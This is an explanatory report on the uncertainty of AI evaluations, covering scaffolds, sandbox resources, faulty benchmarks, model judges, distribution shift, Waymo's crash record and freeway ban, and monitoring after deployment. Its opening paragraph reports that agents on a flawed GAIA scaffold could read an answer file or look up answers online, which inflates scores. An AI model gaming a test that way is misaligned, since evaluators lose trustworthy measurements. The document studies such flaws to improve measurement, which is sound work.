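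Scaffolds can also contain mistakes. Princeton found that its GAIA scaffold gave agents access to a file with the correct answers and revealed the benchmark's name in file paths. Agents could also look up the answers on websites that host copies of the test. These problems could raise scores, while a missing software component made agents fail every task that involved a spreadsheet. Princeton has since fixed these problems. Reading the agents' transcripts could expose them, but repeating the test would not have.

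A coding agent also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the recommended memory and processing power and stopped any program that exceeded them, even briefly. The most generous setting had no limit.

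| Resources | Tasks that failed through infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | Not distinguishable from baseline |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond that amount, they allowed solutions that need more resources. On a statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing several large software packages, which works only if there is enough memory, while others write the mathematics themselves and need much less. Strict limits therefore reward programming that uses few resources, which the evaluator may or may not want to measure.

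On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, providing five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are known to match. It has tested this effect rigorously only on its own models.

### Wrong reference answers

If the reference answer is wrong, a correct response usually counts as a failure. Suppose 3% of the reference answers in a four-option test are wrong at random. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will score about 77.8%, and one with 90% will score about 87.4%. Both scores drop by similar amounts, so their ranking doesn't change.

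Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, including unclear instructions, faulty checking programs and changes in outside software. Repairing the defects raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking (rank correlation 0.96). Someone using the faulty version to choose the best agent would have lost little, but a buyer who required a minimum score could have rejected an agent that met the requirement.

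Removing faulty tasks is quicker than repairing them, but it leaves a smaller test. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy improved for every agent. But for an agent that passes 80% of tasks, the ordinary standard error of a single run rises from 5.7 points with 50 tasks to 7.8 with 26.

Faulty reference answers distort measures of confidence more than measures of accuracy, according to Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). When the reference answer is wrong, an agent that is correct and confident looks overconfident.

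### Scoring by another model

When answers are free text, evaluators often have another language model, called a judge, mark them. A judge may be stricter or more lenient than a person, and this tendency affects every answer it marks.

How much the choice of judge changes the score depends on what the judge has to decide. Hua and colleagues had two judges, one from OpenAI and one from Google, compare answers with a reference on ARC-Challenge. For each of the seven models, the judges' average scores differed by less than a point. Messing had three judges decide whether each of 141 responses was safe. The responses came from four models and answered prompts in AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements about particular responses, and differences in how the judges reacted to the wording of their instructions,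 added another 29%. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", so most of the disagreement concerned a small number of borderline responses.

Across this test and one on political ideology, Messing found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct ones were two to three times as large. With 141 responses and a 94% safe rate, the ordinary standard error of 2.0 points would become 4.3 to 6.7. These figures are uncertain because a standard deviation estimated from three judges has an uncertainty of about 50%. Messing works under contract for MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate and funded the research.

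The usual 95% intervals leave out the choice of judge and prompt, and this omission matters more as the data grow. Messing used 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' replies. With one judge and one prompt, the intervals were about right for 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average verdict of three judges under five prompts only 78% of the time. This test compares a single judge with a panel of judges, not with people, but averaging also raised agreement with the human voters, from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges gave ratings from 1 to 5.

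### Correcting for an imperfect judge

An evaluator who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct the score. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of right answers that it marks as right, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong. The observed rate combines right answers that the judge accepted and wrong answers that it accepted by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

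Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge marks 74% of the answers as correct, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the true rate is (0.74 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.64 / 0.80, or 80%. With 80 right answers out of 100, the judge would accept 72 of the right answers and two of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 74. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

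The correction also magnifies chance. Dividing by 0.80 multiplies any error in the observed rate by 1.25, so for 198 questions the 95% interval is ±7.6 points, compared with ±5.6 for perfect marking. That assumes the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly. In practice, people have to check a sample of its marks. Suppose they check 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones:

| Source | Standard uncertainty (points) | Multiplier | Contribution (points) |
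|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, 198 questions | 3.1 | 1.25 | 3.9 |
| Sensitivity, 100 right answers | 3.0 | −1.00 | 3.0 |
| Specificity, 100 wrong answers | 3.0 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Combined | | | 5.0 |

The interval is now ±9.8 points, from about 70% to 90%. Sensitivity has a larger multiplier than specificity because most of the answers are right. A test with 19,800 questions would still have an interval of ±6.1 points, and narrowing it further would require more human checking. The uncorrected score has a narrower interval, at 74% ± 6.1 points, but on a larger test its interval would exclude the true rate.

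The formula is also accurate only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the test as on the checked sample. In the test of citation checkers, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 97% of the easy cases and 54% of the hard ones. If the people in the example had checked mostly easy answers, and the judge's sensitivity on the test were only 0.80, the judge would mark 66% of answers as correct and the formula would give 70% instead of 80%. Checking a random sample of the test's answers avoids this problem. When comparing models, the evaluator should check a sample for each one, because a judge may be more lenient towards some writing styles than others.

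### How much wider should the interval be?

For short questions with known answers and a sound scoring method, the usual interval is only slightly too narrow. In Messing's MMLU experiment, intervals that did not account for the prompt contained the true accuracy 91% and 93% of the time, instead of 95%, at the two smallest budgets.

The difference is much larger for agents. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models under six scaffolds. The scaffold's effect on a model's score relative to other models had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals, which reflect only variation between reruns, separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing added the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. These wider intervals suit claims about a model's performance under any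 reasonable scaffold. A firm that has already chosen its scaffold can test the models with it and leave out the 3.5 points for variation between scaffolds.

These effects bias the score when a developer tries several set-ups and reports the best. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.73 points, as in the budget for the 80% score, the best of ten prompts will score about 2.7 points above the average. Messing cites Singh and colleagues, who found that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch and published only the top score.

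The most common remedy is to repeat the test. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, requires at least five attempts per task for its leaderboard (*DeltaSelect*, 2026). Repeating the same set-up reduces the noise between runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of scaffold or judge. Averaging over several prompts or judges is often more cost-effective. On AILuminate, using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while Messing's full design cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%.

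The scaffold, reasoning effort, faulty tasks and, for some models, temperature have all changed scores by more than the one to three points that often separate leading models. The judge can also change scores by more than that when it has to assess safety or quality. For a setting that the user controls, such as reasoning effort, the evaluator should report the level tested.

| Factor | Measured effect (points) | What deals with it |
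|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording, short questions | Range of 0.4 to 6 | Averaging over several prompts |
| Misformatted answers | Up to 12% of answers lost | Better scoring, and disclosure of the rate |
| Random seed | Standard deviation of 0 to 3 between runs | Repetition |
| Temperature | 0 to 15 | Disclosure |
| Hardware and batch size | Standard deviation of up to 9 on 30 questions | Repetition across hardware, and a larger test |
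| Reasoning effort | 0 to 18 | Disclosure |
| Scaffold | Standard deviation of 3.5; up to 29 for one model | Disclosure, or averaging if users' scaffolds differ |
| Sandbox resources | 1.5 to 6 | Disclosure |
| Faulty tasks and reference answers | Up to 12 | None of the three; the evaluator has to repair the test |
| Judge that compares answers with a reference | Less than 1 | Disclosure |
| Judge that assesses safety or quality | Standard error two to three times as large | Averaging over judges, and correction from human checks |

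## Does a measured performance hold under other conditions and in use?

Evaluators choose the prompt and the scaffold, but they cannot control the patients, accents or weather that a system encounters after release. A difference between the cases in a test and those in use is called a *distribution shift*. The usual uncertainty interval assumes that the mix of cases in use is the same as in the test, so it does not account for a shift. Defining the boundary of the operating domain helps only if somebody notices when a case falls outside it.

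### Users, sites and patients

The way real users write can change a score by more than the ±5.6 points in the running example. Romanou and colleagues found this with typos, Rabanser and colleagues with paraphrased agent tasks, and Sälevä and colleagues with changes of language.

In medicine, a new site can change what a result means even if the system works exactly as before. Take an imaginary system that detects 90% of pneumonias on chest X-rays and correctly clears 80% of patients without pneumonia:

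| Setting | Patients with pneumonia | Accuracy | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 20% | 82% | 53% |
| Screening clinic | 2% | 80% | 8% |

In the clinic, 11 of every 12 alarms are false, yet accuracy falls by only two points, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the system had transferred well. The 90% and 80% may not hold there either, because a clinic may see earlier and fainter cases or use a different X-ray machine.

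### One system in several cities

Driverless taxis provide unusually good data on how performance varies by place, because US companies have to report their crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared crash rates in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers used reports from 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off. They then kept only the crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, which were 22% of 736. Of these, 64 involved cars from Waymo, the Alphabet-owned taxi company, with no human driver in control.

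Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The 95% interval, which reflects chance variation in a count of 64 crashes, is roughly 59% to 75%. The results varied much more between cities. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Some of this variation is due to chance, especially in Austin, where the sample was small. Still, the interval around the average is a poor guide to the crash rate in any one city.

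Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. These are its rates for crashes in which anyone was injured:

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
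| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. The reduction is larger in San Francisco than in Los Angeles mainly because San Francisco's human benchmark is 2.7 times as high. Predicting the reduction in a sixth city therefore requires estimates of both the human rate and Waymo's rate there.

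San Francisco has the largest reduction in this table but a small one in the IIHS study. The two analyses cover different periods, and only the IIHS study includes crashes without injuries. For injury crashes in all cities combined, they show similar reductions of 81% and 82%.

### Reweighting results to a new mix

If an evaluator has separate results for each kind of case, they can estimate performance for a different mix without a new test. Each test case gets a weight equal to its group's share in use divided by its group's share in the test. Suppose a hospital wants to use the results of a test on 1,000 X-rays, but takes far more of its images with portable machines:

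| Machine | Test images | Accuracy | Share of test | Share at the hospital | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 900 | 92% | 90% | 40% | 0.44 |
| Portable | 100 | 70% | 10% | 60% | 6 |

The test score is 89.8%, with an interval of ±1.9 points. The reweighted estimate for the hospital is:

0.4 × 92% + 0.6 × 70% = 78.8%

Its interval is ±5.4 points, almost three times as wide, because 60% of the estimate now rests on 100 images. Statisticians summarise this loss as an *effective sample size*:

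n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² ≈ 265

The 1,000 images are worth about 265 images drawn from the hospital's own mix.

By the same arithmetic, a fleet that divided its miles equally between Phoenix and Los Angeles would have an injury-crash rate of 0.71 against a human benchmark of 2.22, a reduction of 68% instead of 82%.

Reweighting assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same. If the hospital's portable machines are older than those in the test, or if it uses them for sicker patients, the 70% is wrong and so is the estimate. An evaluator can split the groups further, by age of machine or severity of illness, but each split leaves fewer images per group.

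The method fails for kinds of image that were not in the test. Suppose that 10% of the hospital's images are phone photographs of printed X-rays, and the rest are divided between the machines as before. The weight for the photographs would be 10% divided by zero. The other images contribute 70.9 percentage points to the hospital's accuracy, and the photographs could contribute anywhere from 0 to 10. The hospital's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 70.9% to 80.9%, before allowing for sampling error, and testing more images from the two kinds of machine would not narrow that range.

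Waymo reweights its benchmark, the human crash rate, to match where its cars drive, because crash rates differ within a city and a taxi service does much of its driving in busy areas. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, so reweighting can't turn these results into a crash rate for a snowy winter.

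### Three sources of uncertainty in use

A test average applies to a population of cases, but a driver or doctor has to decide about one case at a time. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) addresses this problem with a scheme that divides the uncertainty of a model's output by source. The scheme was developed at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany.

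*Model fit* is the uncertainty due to the model's limits, and ordinary test accuracy measures it. *Data quality* is the added uncertainty from poor inputs, such as a dark or blurred image. *Scope compliance* is the likelihood that the model is being used on the population its developers intended and tested it for. In Kläs's example, that population is all valid traffic signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. Using the model in the United States would put it out of scope, however clear the images.

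The scheme corresponds closely to the terms of an uncertainty budget. Data quality covers influencing factors that vary inside the operating domain, while scope compliance concerns the domain's boundary. An evaluator can estimate the scheme's first two components from a representative test set. Scope compliance, the third, cannot be determined from test results because it depends on where the system is now.

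Kläs's population is also specific to a point in time. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017, so a model tested on the signs of 2016 became slightly out of date without any change to the car or the road. This is *concept drift*, in which the right answer for a given input changes over time. Since test data always come from the past, Kläs considers concept drift unavoidable in the long run for most systems.

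### A bound for each case

Many models give a confidence value with each output, but Kläs identifies a weakness in relying on it. An image's resolution does not help a model decide which traffic sign the image shows, so training tends to discard that information, even though it is very useful for judging whether the answer can be trusted. One remedy is to have a separate model estimate the uncertainty.

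An *uncertainty wrapper* is a separate model of this kind. It leaves the original model unchanged and uses information about the conditions, such as rain sensor readings, the brightness of the image and the sign's size in pixels. A decision tree divides test cases into groups with different error rates. The developer then counts each group's errors on fresh cases and calculates an upper confidence limit for its error rate. In use, the wrapper finds the current image's group and reports that group's limit.

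For an imaginary sign reader with two groups, the results might be:

| Conditions | Fresh cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, sharp image | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Dark or blurred image | 100 | 8 | 8% | 14% |

The overall error rate of 1.2% doesn't describe either the daylight or the dark images well. The car could act on a reading made in daylight but slow down for a second look in the dark, where the upper limit on the error rate is 14%. That limit is high partly because there were only 100 dark images. With 1,000 images and the same 8% error rate, it would be about 9.6%.

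The wrapper also has to allow for scope. If it treats every out-of-scope case as a failure, the combined limit is:

1 − (1 − error limit) × (1 − probability of being out of scope)

For a sharp daylight image with a 5% probability of being out of scope, this gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%. Almost all of it comes from the scope term, which is also the least reliable number in the calculation because nobody can randomly sample everything outside the domain the way a developer can sample dark images within it.

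The system reports a wrapper's limit for a single image, but the limit is an average over a group. If stickers on signs cause errors and the tree does not include stickers as a factor, a sign covered with them gets the same 1% limit as a clean one. The limits must also be estimated from cases not used in development, because estimates from the development data tend to be overconfident.

### Checks on whether a case is in scope

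A clock or a satellite position is enough to check some boundaries of the operating domain. For departures that nobody anticipated, Kläs points to novelty detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* demonstrates one such method on German traffic signs. The method collects images in batches of 50 and takes the network's internal representation of each image from the layer just before the output. It then compresses these representations and calculates a statistical distance between the batch and the training data. The developers made 1,500 batches with increasing amounts of artificial damage, such as blur and fog, and measured the network's accuracy on each. They used the results to fit a curve that predicts inaccuracy from distance.

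The test compared ordinary batches with batches from other data sets. The score stayed between 0 and 0.11 for ten batches of German traffic signs, and between 0.88 and 1.00 for ten batches of house numbers from street photographs. A second test used a person detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with out-of-scope images from Cityscapes, a data set of street scenes. The scores were 0.01 to 0.15 for COCO and 0.43 to 0.47 for Cityscapes.

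The method separated the data sets perfectly in both tests, but each test used only twenty batches. The method also leaves the developer to choose the alarm threshold before knowing what data the system will encounter. A threshold of 0.5 would have caught every batch of house numbers but missed every batch of street scenes, while 0.3 would have worked in both tests.

A high score may not mean poor performance. The developers fitted the curve to blur, fog and similar damage, but unfamiliar images can differ from the training data in other ways. A person detector might work well on street scenes that score 0.44. The opposite error, a low score when performance is poor, is more dangerous. The distance depends on what the network represents internally, so if the network does not represent the feature that makes a scene unusual, the scene may get a low score.

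Working in batches also makes single unusual cases almost impossible to detect. Fraunhofer IESE uses several distances, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Replacing one image in a batch of 50 can change this distance by at most 1/50, or 0.02, while chance alone pushes it above about 0.19 in one ordinary batch out of twenty. A batch could therefore need ten unfamiliar images to stand out, and a car passing one horse-drawn carriage would not trigger an alarm. Batches are better suited to detecting gradual changes, such as a dirty lens or a new season.

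Even a good detector of single cases produces mostly false alarms when departures are rare. If one case in 1,000 is out of scope, and the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. The operator can raise the threshold, which means missing more real departures, or find a response with drawbacks small enough that it can be used often, such as slowing a shuttle down rather than stopping it in a live traffic lane.

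### Waymo's cars on the freeway

In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have been over the same distance. California barred the cars from its freeways less than two months later.

Waymo reported 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past signs marking the ramp as closed. Waymo paused freeway rides in several cities in May, and its June recall kept the affected cars off freeways until they had new software.

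By autumn Waymo's cars were back on freeways, and the incidents resumed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The Associated Press, in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day another car tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

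On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the Route 101 incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but rides on surface streets continued. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

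The crash record is consistent with the ban. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo says that it concentrates on surface streets because its freeway mileage is still limited. The record would therefore provide little evidence about freeways even if the cars had crashed there. None of the incidents was a collision, so none would have counted toward a crash rate anyway.

Waymo argues that its crash rate would be higher if its cars could not handle many of the difficult situations that people face. This argument is good for common hazards, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car, because failures there would soon raise the crash rate, but it is much weaker for rare ones. If the cars met a closed lane once every million miles and injured someone half of those times, their injury-crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 1.17 per million miles, which is still 69% below the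 human benchmark.

Calculating a failure rate for closed lanes from the 11 incidents in October and November would also require the number of closures the cars handled correctly. Before the cars return, the department wants evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A test of closures alone could provide part of that evidence without hundreds of millions of miles of driving. If the cars handled 300 randomly chosen closures without a failure, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%.

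Closures are also a difficult boundary. A map can show which roads are freeways, but road crews open and close lanes overnight, so the car often has to recognise a closure from its signs and cones. If it misses them, both its driving and its check that it is still within its domain fail. Waymo's remedy for now, according to Rivers, is to keep all 4,488 cars in the November recall off freeways. This excludes far more driving than the closures themselves, but the cars can check this boundary on a map. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, likewise describes the DMV's order as a freeway restriction added to Waymo's permit.

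The surface-street figures are also uncertain. Allowing for chance variation in Waymo's count of about 180 injury crashes, the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. But the human benchmark also includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. If the correction divides the police figures by 0.68, leaving it out would lower the reduction to about 74%, a change larger than the width of the 79% to 85% range. The correction is well founded, since people are known to underreport crashes, but Waymo acknowledges that its size may differ between cities and that an interval for it is hard to calculate.

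The record also combines miles from every software release since the service began. Waymo does this to have enough miles, and researchers studying older safety features have done the same. But the result describes a series of systems, and the next release will not have driven any of those miles. Waymo uses a separate assessment before deployment, rather than this record, to decide whether a release is safe enough.

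### Monitoring after deployment

If neither the test result nor the boundary of the operating domain is certain to hold, measurement has to continue after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports what NIST learned about such monitoring from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The study collects their views and does not measure how well any monitoring method works.

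The participants agreed that monitoring is necessary, but not on how to do it. They said that trusted standards are lacking and that it is often unclear what to measure or what to do when a monitor detects an anomaly. Suitable measures differ so much between uses that general tools are hard to build. Monitoring is also a form of measurement, so its results have their own uncertainty. One participant said that recording this uncertainty was important but "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

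Many of the difficulties arise because a model's developer often does not know how customers use it, and customers cannot inspect its internals. Activity logs could help both, but they may contain personal data that the holder cannot legally share. Participants also complained that collections of AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage, so a growing list may reflect more reporting rather than more failures.

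Companies must report driverless car crashes, whereas most AI systems have no mandatory incident reporting. But companies don't have to report miles driven, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, the only one to publish its driverless mileage. IIHS's president concluded that the present system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

If an organisation can check outputs itself, the number it needs to check depends on how small a decline it wants to detect. Suppose a hospital's system was right in 90% of test cases, and the staff want to notice a fall to 85%. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, they need to check about 315 randomly chosen cases. At 20 cases a week, that takes almost four months, during which the system may be making 50% more errors than it did in the test. If the staff instead tested each week's results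 separately at the same 5% rate, they would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

More checking shortens the delay, but Rao and colleagues reported concern that people cannot keep up as systems spread to more users. Some participants asked how to combine human checks with a language model acting as judge. The correction for an imperfect judge applies here too, but staff have to keep checking the judge's recent marks, because a shift in the cases may also change its error rates.

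When monitoring finds a decline, the usual remedy is to retrain or replace the model. Kläs also mentions combining several models trained on data from different periods. Each of these produces a new system that the old performance figure no longer describes. Suppliers also update their AI models on their own schedule, and the workshop participants found it hard to ensure that they could monitor new features before using them.

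## Can a general-purpose model have an operating domain?

Certifiers want a defined operating domain before they accept a performance figure, but developers sell general-purpose models for nearly any text, image or task. A domain can be sampled even if its inputs are too varied to list. For example, nobody can list every photograph a car's camera might take, but an engineer can sample them by driving. There is no comparable way to sample requests to a general-purpose model, because nobody has agreed which requests belong to its domain.

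Records show that actual requests are varied. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analyses 14.44 million searches that AI agents sent to one service between June and December 2025. Most distinct queries were rare. Random pairs of queries had an average similarity of 0.12, on a scale where unrelated vectors average about 0.

A general-purpose model also has no reference distribution of requests. Some users send mostly routine requests and others mostly difficult ones, and neither mix is a more correct basis for measuring the model's accuracy.

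The mix of requests can also change because the model has improved. Suppose a model answers 95% of routine requests and 40% of difficult ones correctly, and 10% of requests are difficult. The next version answers 97% and 60% correctly, so users send it difficult requests more often, and these rise to 30% of the total. Accuracy in use falls from 89.5% to 85.9%, although the new version is better at both kinds of request. On the old mix, which users no longer send, it would have scored 93.3%.

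### A domain for each application

The most direct answer is to define an operating domain for each product built on the model instead of for the model itself. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise discharge letters can describe and sample those letters. Schweighofer and colleagues note that general models often need further training on a smaller, task-specific dataset before they suit a particular application. The certifiers' three-part definition applies to the resulting system. This approach also fits legal duties that depend on a system's intended purpose.

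NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), launched in July 2026, organises tests by application. Under the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), an organisation can submit an unpublished dataset with a task and receive measurements of leading models on that task. Developers can submit models but do not see the data, so they cannot train on it. AITE started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

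NIST warns in its *FAQs* on the programme that the early results "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks". NIST thinks some generalisation may become possible once there are many datasets.

Three tests are too few to estimate a model's average score over a wider population of tasks. Suppose a model scores 50%, 60% and 70%, so the average is 60% and the standard deviation between tasks is 10 points. If the tasks were a random sample of that population, the 95% interval for the population average would be about ±25 points. The interval is this wide because three results give a poor estimate of the spread between tasks. With 100 tasks and the same spread, it would narrow to ±2 points. But the score on one new task could still easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%, so an organisation with its own task would still have to test on it.

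The tasks will not be a random sample either, because in the early phases NIST will choose data providers partly by how easy their tests are to integrate and how much impact it expects from them. That is sensible for a new programme, but it means the average will describe only the tasks NIST accepted.

Defining a domain for each application works well for narrow products, and a buyer with a specific use should prefer it to the other answers. Its main drawback is repetition. If 1,000 firms each mark 200 cases to get an interval of about ±5.6 points, they mark 200,000 cases in total, and they may have to do it again when the developer replaces the model. The approach also does not help with general products, such as a chat assistant for office workers.

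### A profile of separate figures

A developer can also report separate figures by task, language and difficulty, and leave readers to weight them. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) proposes a hierarchy of domains and tasks in which every claim of generality must be explicitly placed. Under this scheme, there might be evidence that one household robot can handle objects indoors and that another can find its way around a home, but neither result would count as evidence about household tasks in general.

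Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* contains a simple profile by difficulty. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, gave two OpenAI models tasks on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

An overall average would have hidden both the large gain on easy tasks and the lack of any success on elite ones. Both models also did slightly better on hard tasks than on medium ones. This could be chance, or the labels may not match how difficult the tasks are for models, as NIST found with the GPQA Diamond questions.

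The number of cases needed for a profile grows quickly. Ten tasks, 20 languages and four levels of difficulty make 800 cells. With 100 cases in each, the evaluator needs 80,000 cases, and a cell with a score of 80% still has an interval of about ±8 points. Partial pooling can narrow these intervals.

Each cell also needs its own reference distribution. "Medium-difficulty legal questions in Polish" could mean questions from law students or from people facing eviction, and a model may do better on one than on the other. Some uncertainty about the mix of questions remains within a cell, but less than for the whole model, because the questions have more in common.

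### Estimating the distribution from usage logs

A company that runs a popular model has records of what people ask it. These records could provide a reference distribution, if the company can use them without exposing private conversations.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that does this for an office chat assistant with hundreds of millions of users. After each session, a language model classifies the conversation along a fixed set of dimensions, and only this coded summary leaves the live system. Each day, the software counts how often each code and each pair of codes occurs. The developers use the counts to detect changes in usage and to generate artificial test requests with a similar mix. They had built their older test sets by hand to cover the product's functions, not to match how people use it.

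The counts protect privacy by omitting most of the information, but this also limits what the test set can represent. Suppose three yes/no properties, such as a long document, a request for a table and a second language, each occur in half of all requests, and each pair occurs in a quarter. All three could then occur together in anywhere from none to a quarter of requests without changing the daily counts. If the assistant fails mainly on that combination, a test set built from the counts could greatly over- or underestimate its accuracy. Artificial requests may also be easier than real ones with the same codes.

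Asking users for consent avoids some of these problems but introduces selection bias. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) used WildChat, a collection of a million requests from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. People with confidential work have good reason to refuse that offer.

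Seegmiller and Preum found that English requests in WildChat differed between periods, groups of users and places. On their main measure, where lower values mean a greater difference, requests from different periods averaged 0.54 and requests from different places 0.05. They then trained small models on requests from one setting and compared them, in a second setting, with models trained on requests from that second setting. The models trained elsewhere lost 73% of the comparisons on average, with GPT-4o as the judge. This loss rate doesn't measure how much accuracy fell, and it may be lower for large models with much broader training. The study can't show how much users changed their requests because the models had improved, since new users were arriving at the same time.

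Old logs are therefore a doubtful guide to future use. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) studies how quickly test results go out of date. It uses dated test cases, so the same model can have a separate score for each period. On more recent cases, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in a test of scientific citations but better in a test about news. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the evaluation was 12 months old instead of one.

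Using only recent cases makes an accuracy estimate less precise, because there are fewer of them. Suppose a company marks 200 requests a month and accuracy is about 80%. If accuracy is falling by 1 point a month, predicting next month's accuracy from the average of the last 12 months gives a typical error of 6.6 points, while using the latest month alone gives 3.0. If accuracy is falling by only 0.2 points a month, the 12-month average is better, with a typical error of 1.5 points against 2.8. Forecasting methods that give recent months more weight are a compromise, and in the monthly tests by Thomas and colleagues they all predicted better than the latest score alone.

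Logs are useful to a company that wants to know how its current product performs for its current users. They are much less useful for a new model, because its users have not yet discovered what to ask it.

### A capability under fixed test conditions

An evaluator can also report only what the model did in one exactly described test, without specifying a domain of use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in December 2026 with Zero Energy, a *cyber range* (a simulated computer network for testing attacks and defences). Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built no deliberate weaknesses into it, and the model's task was to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

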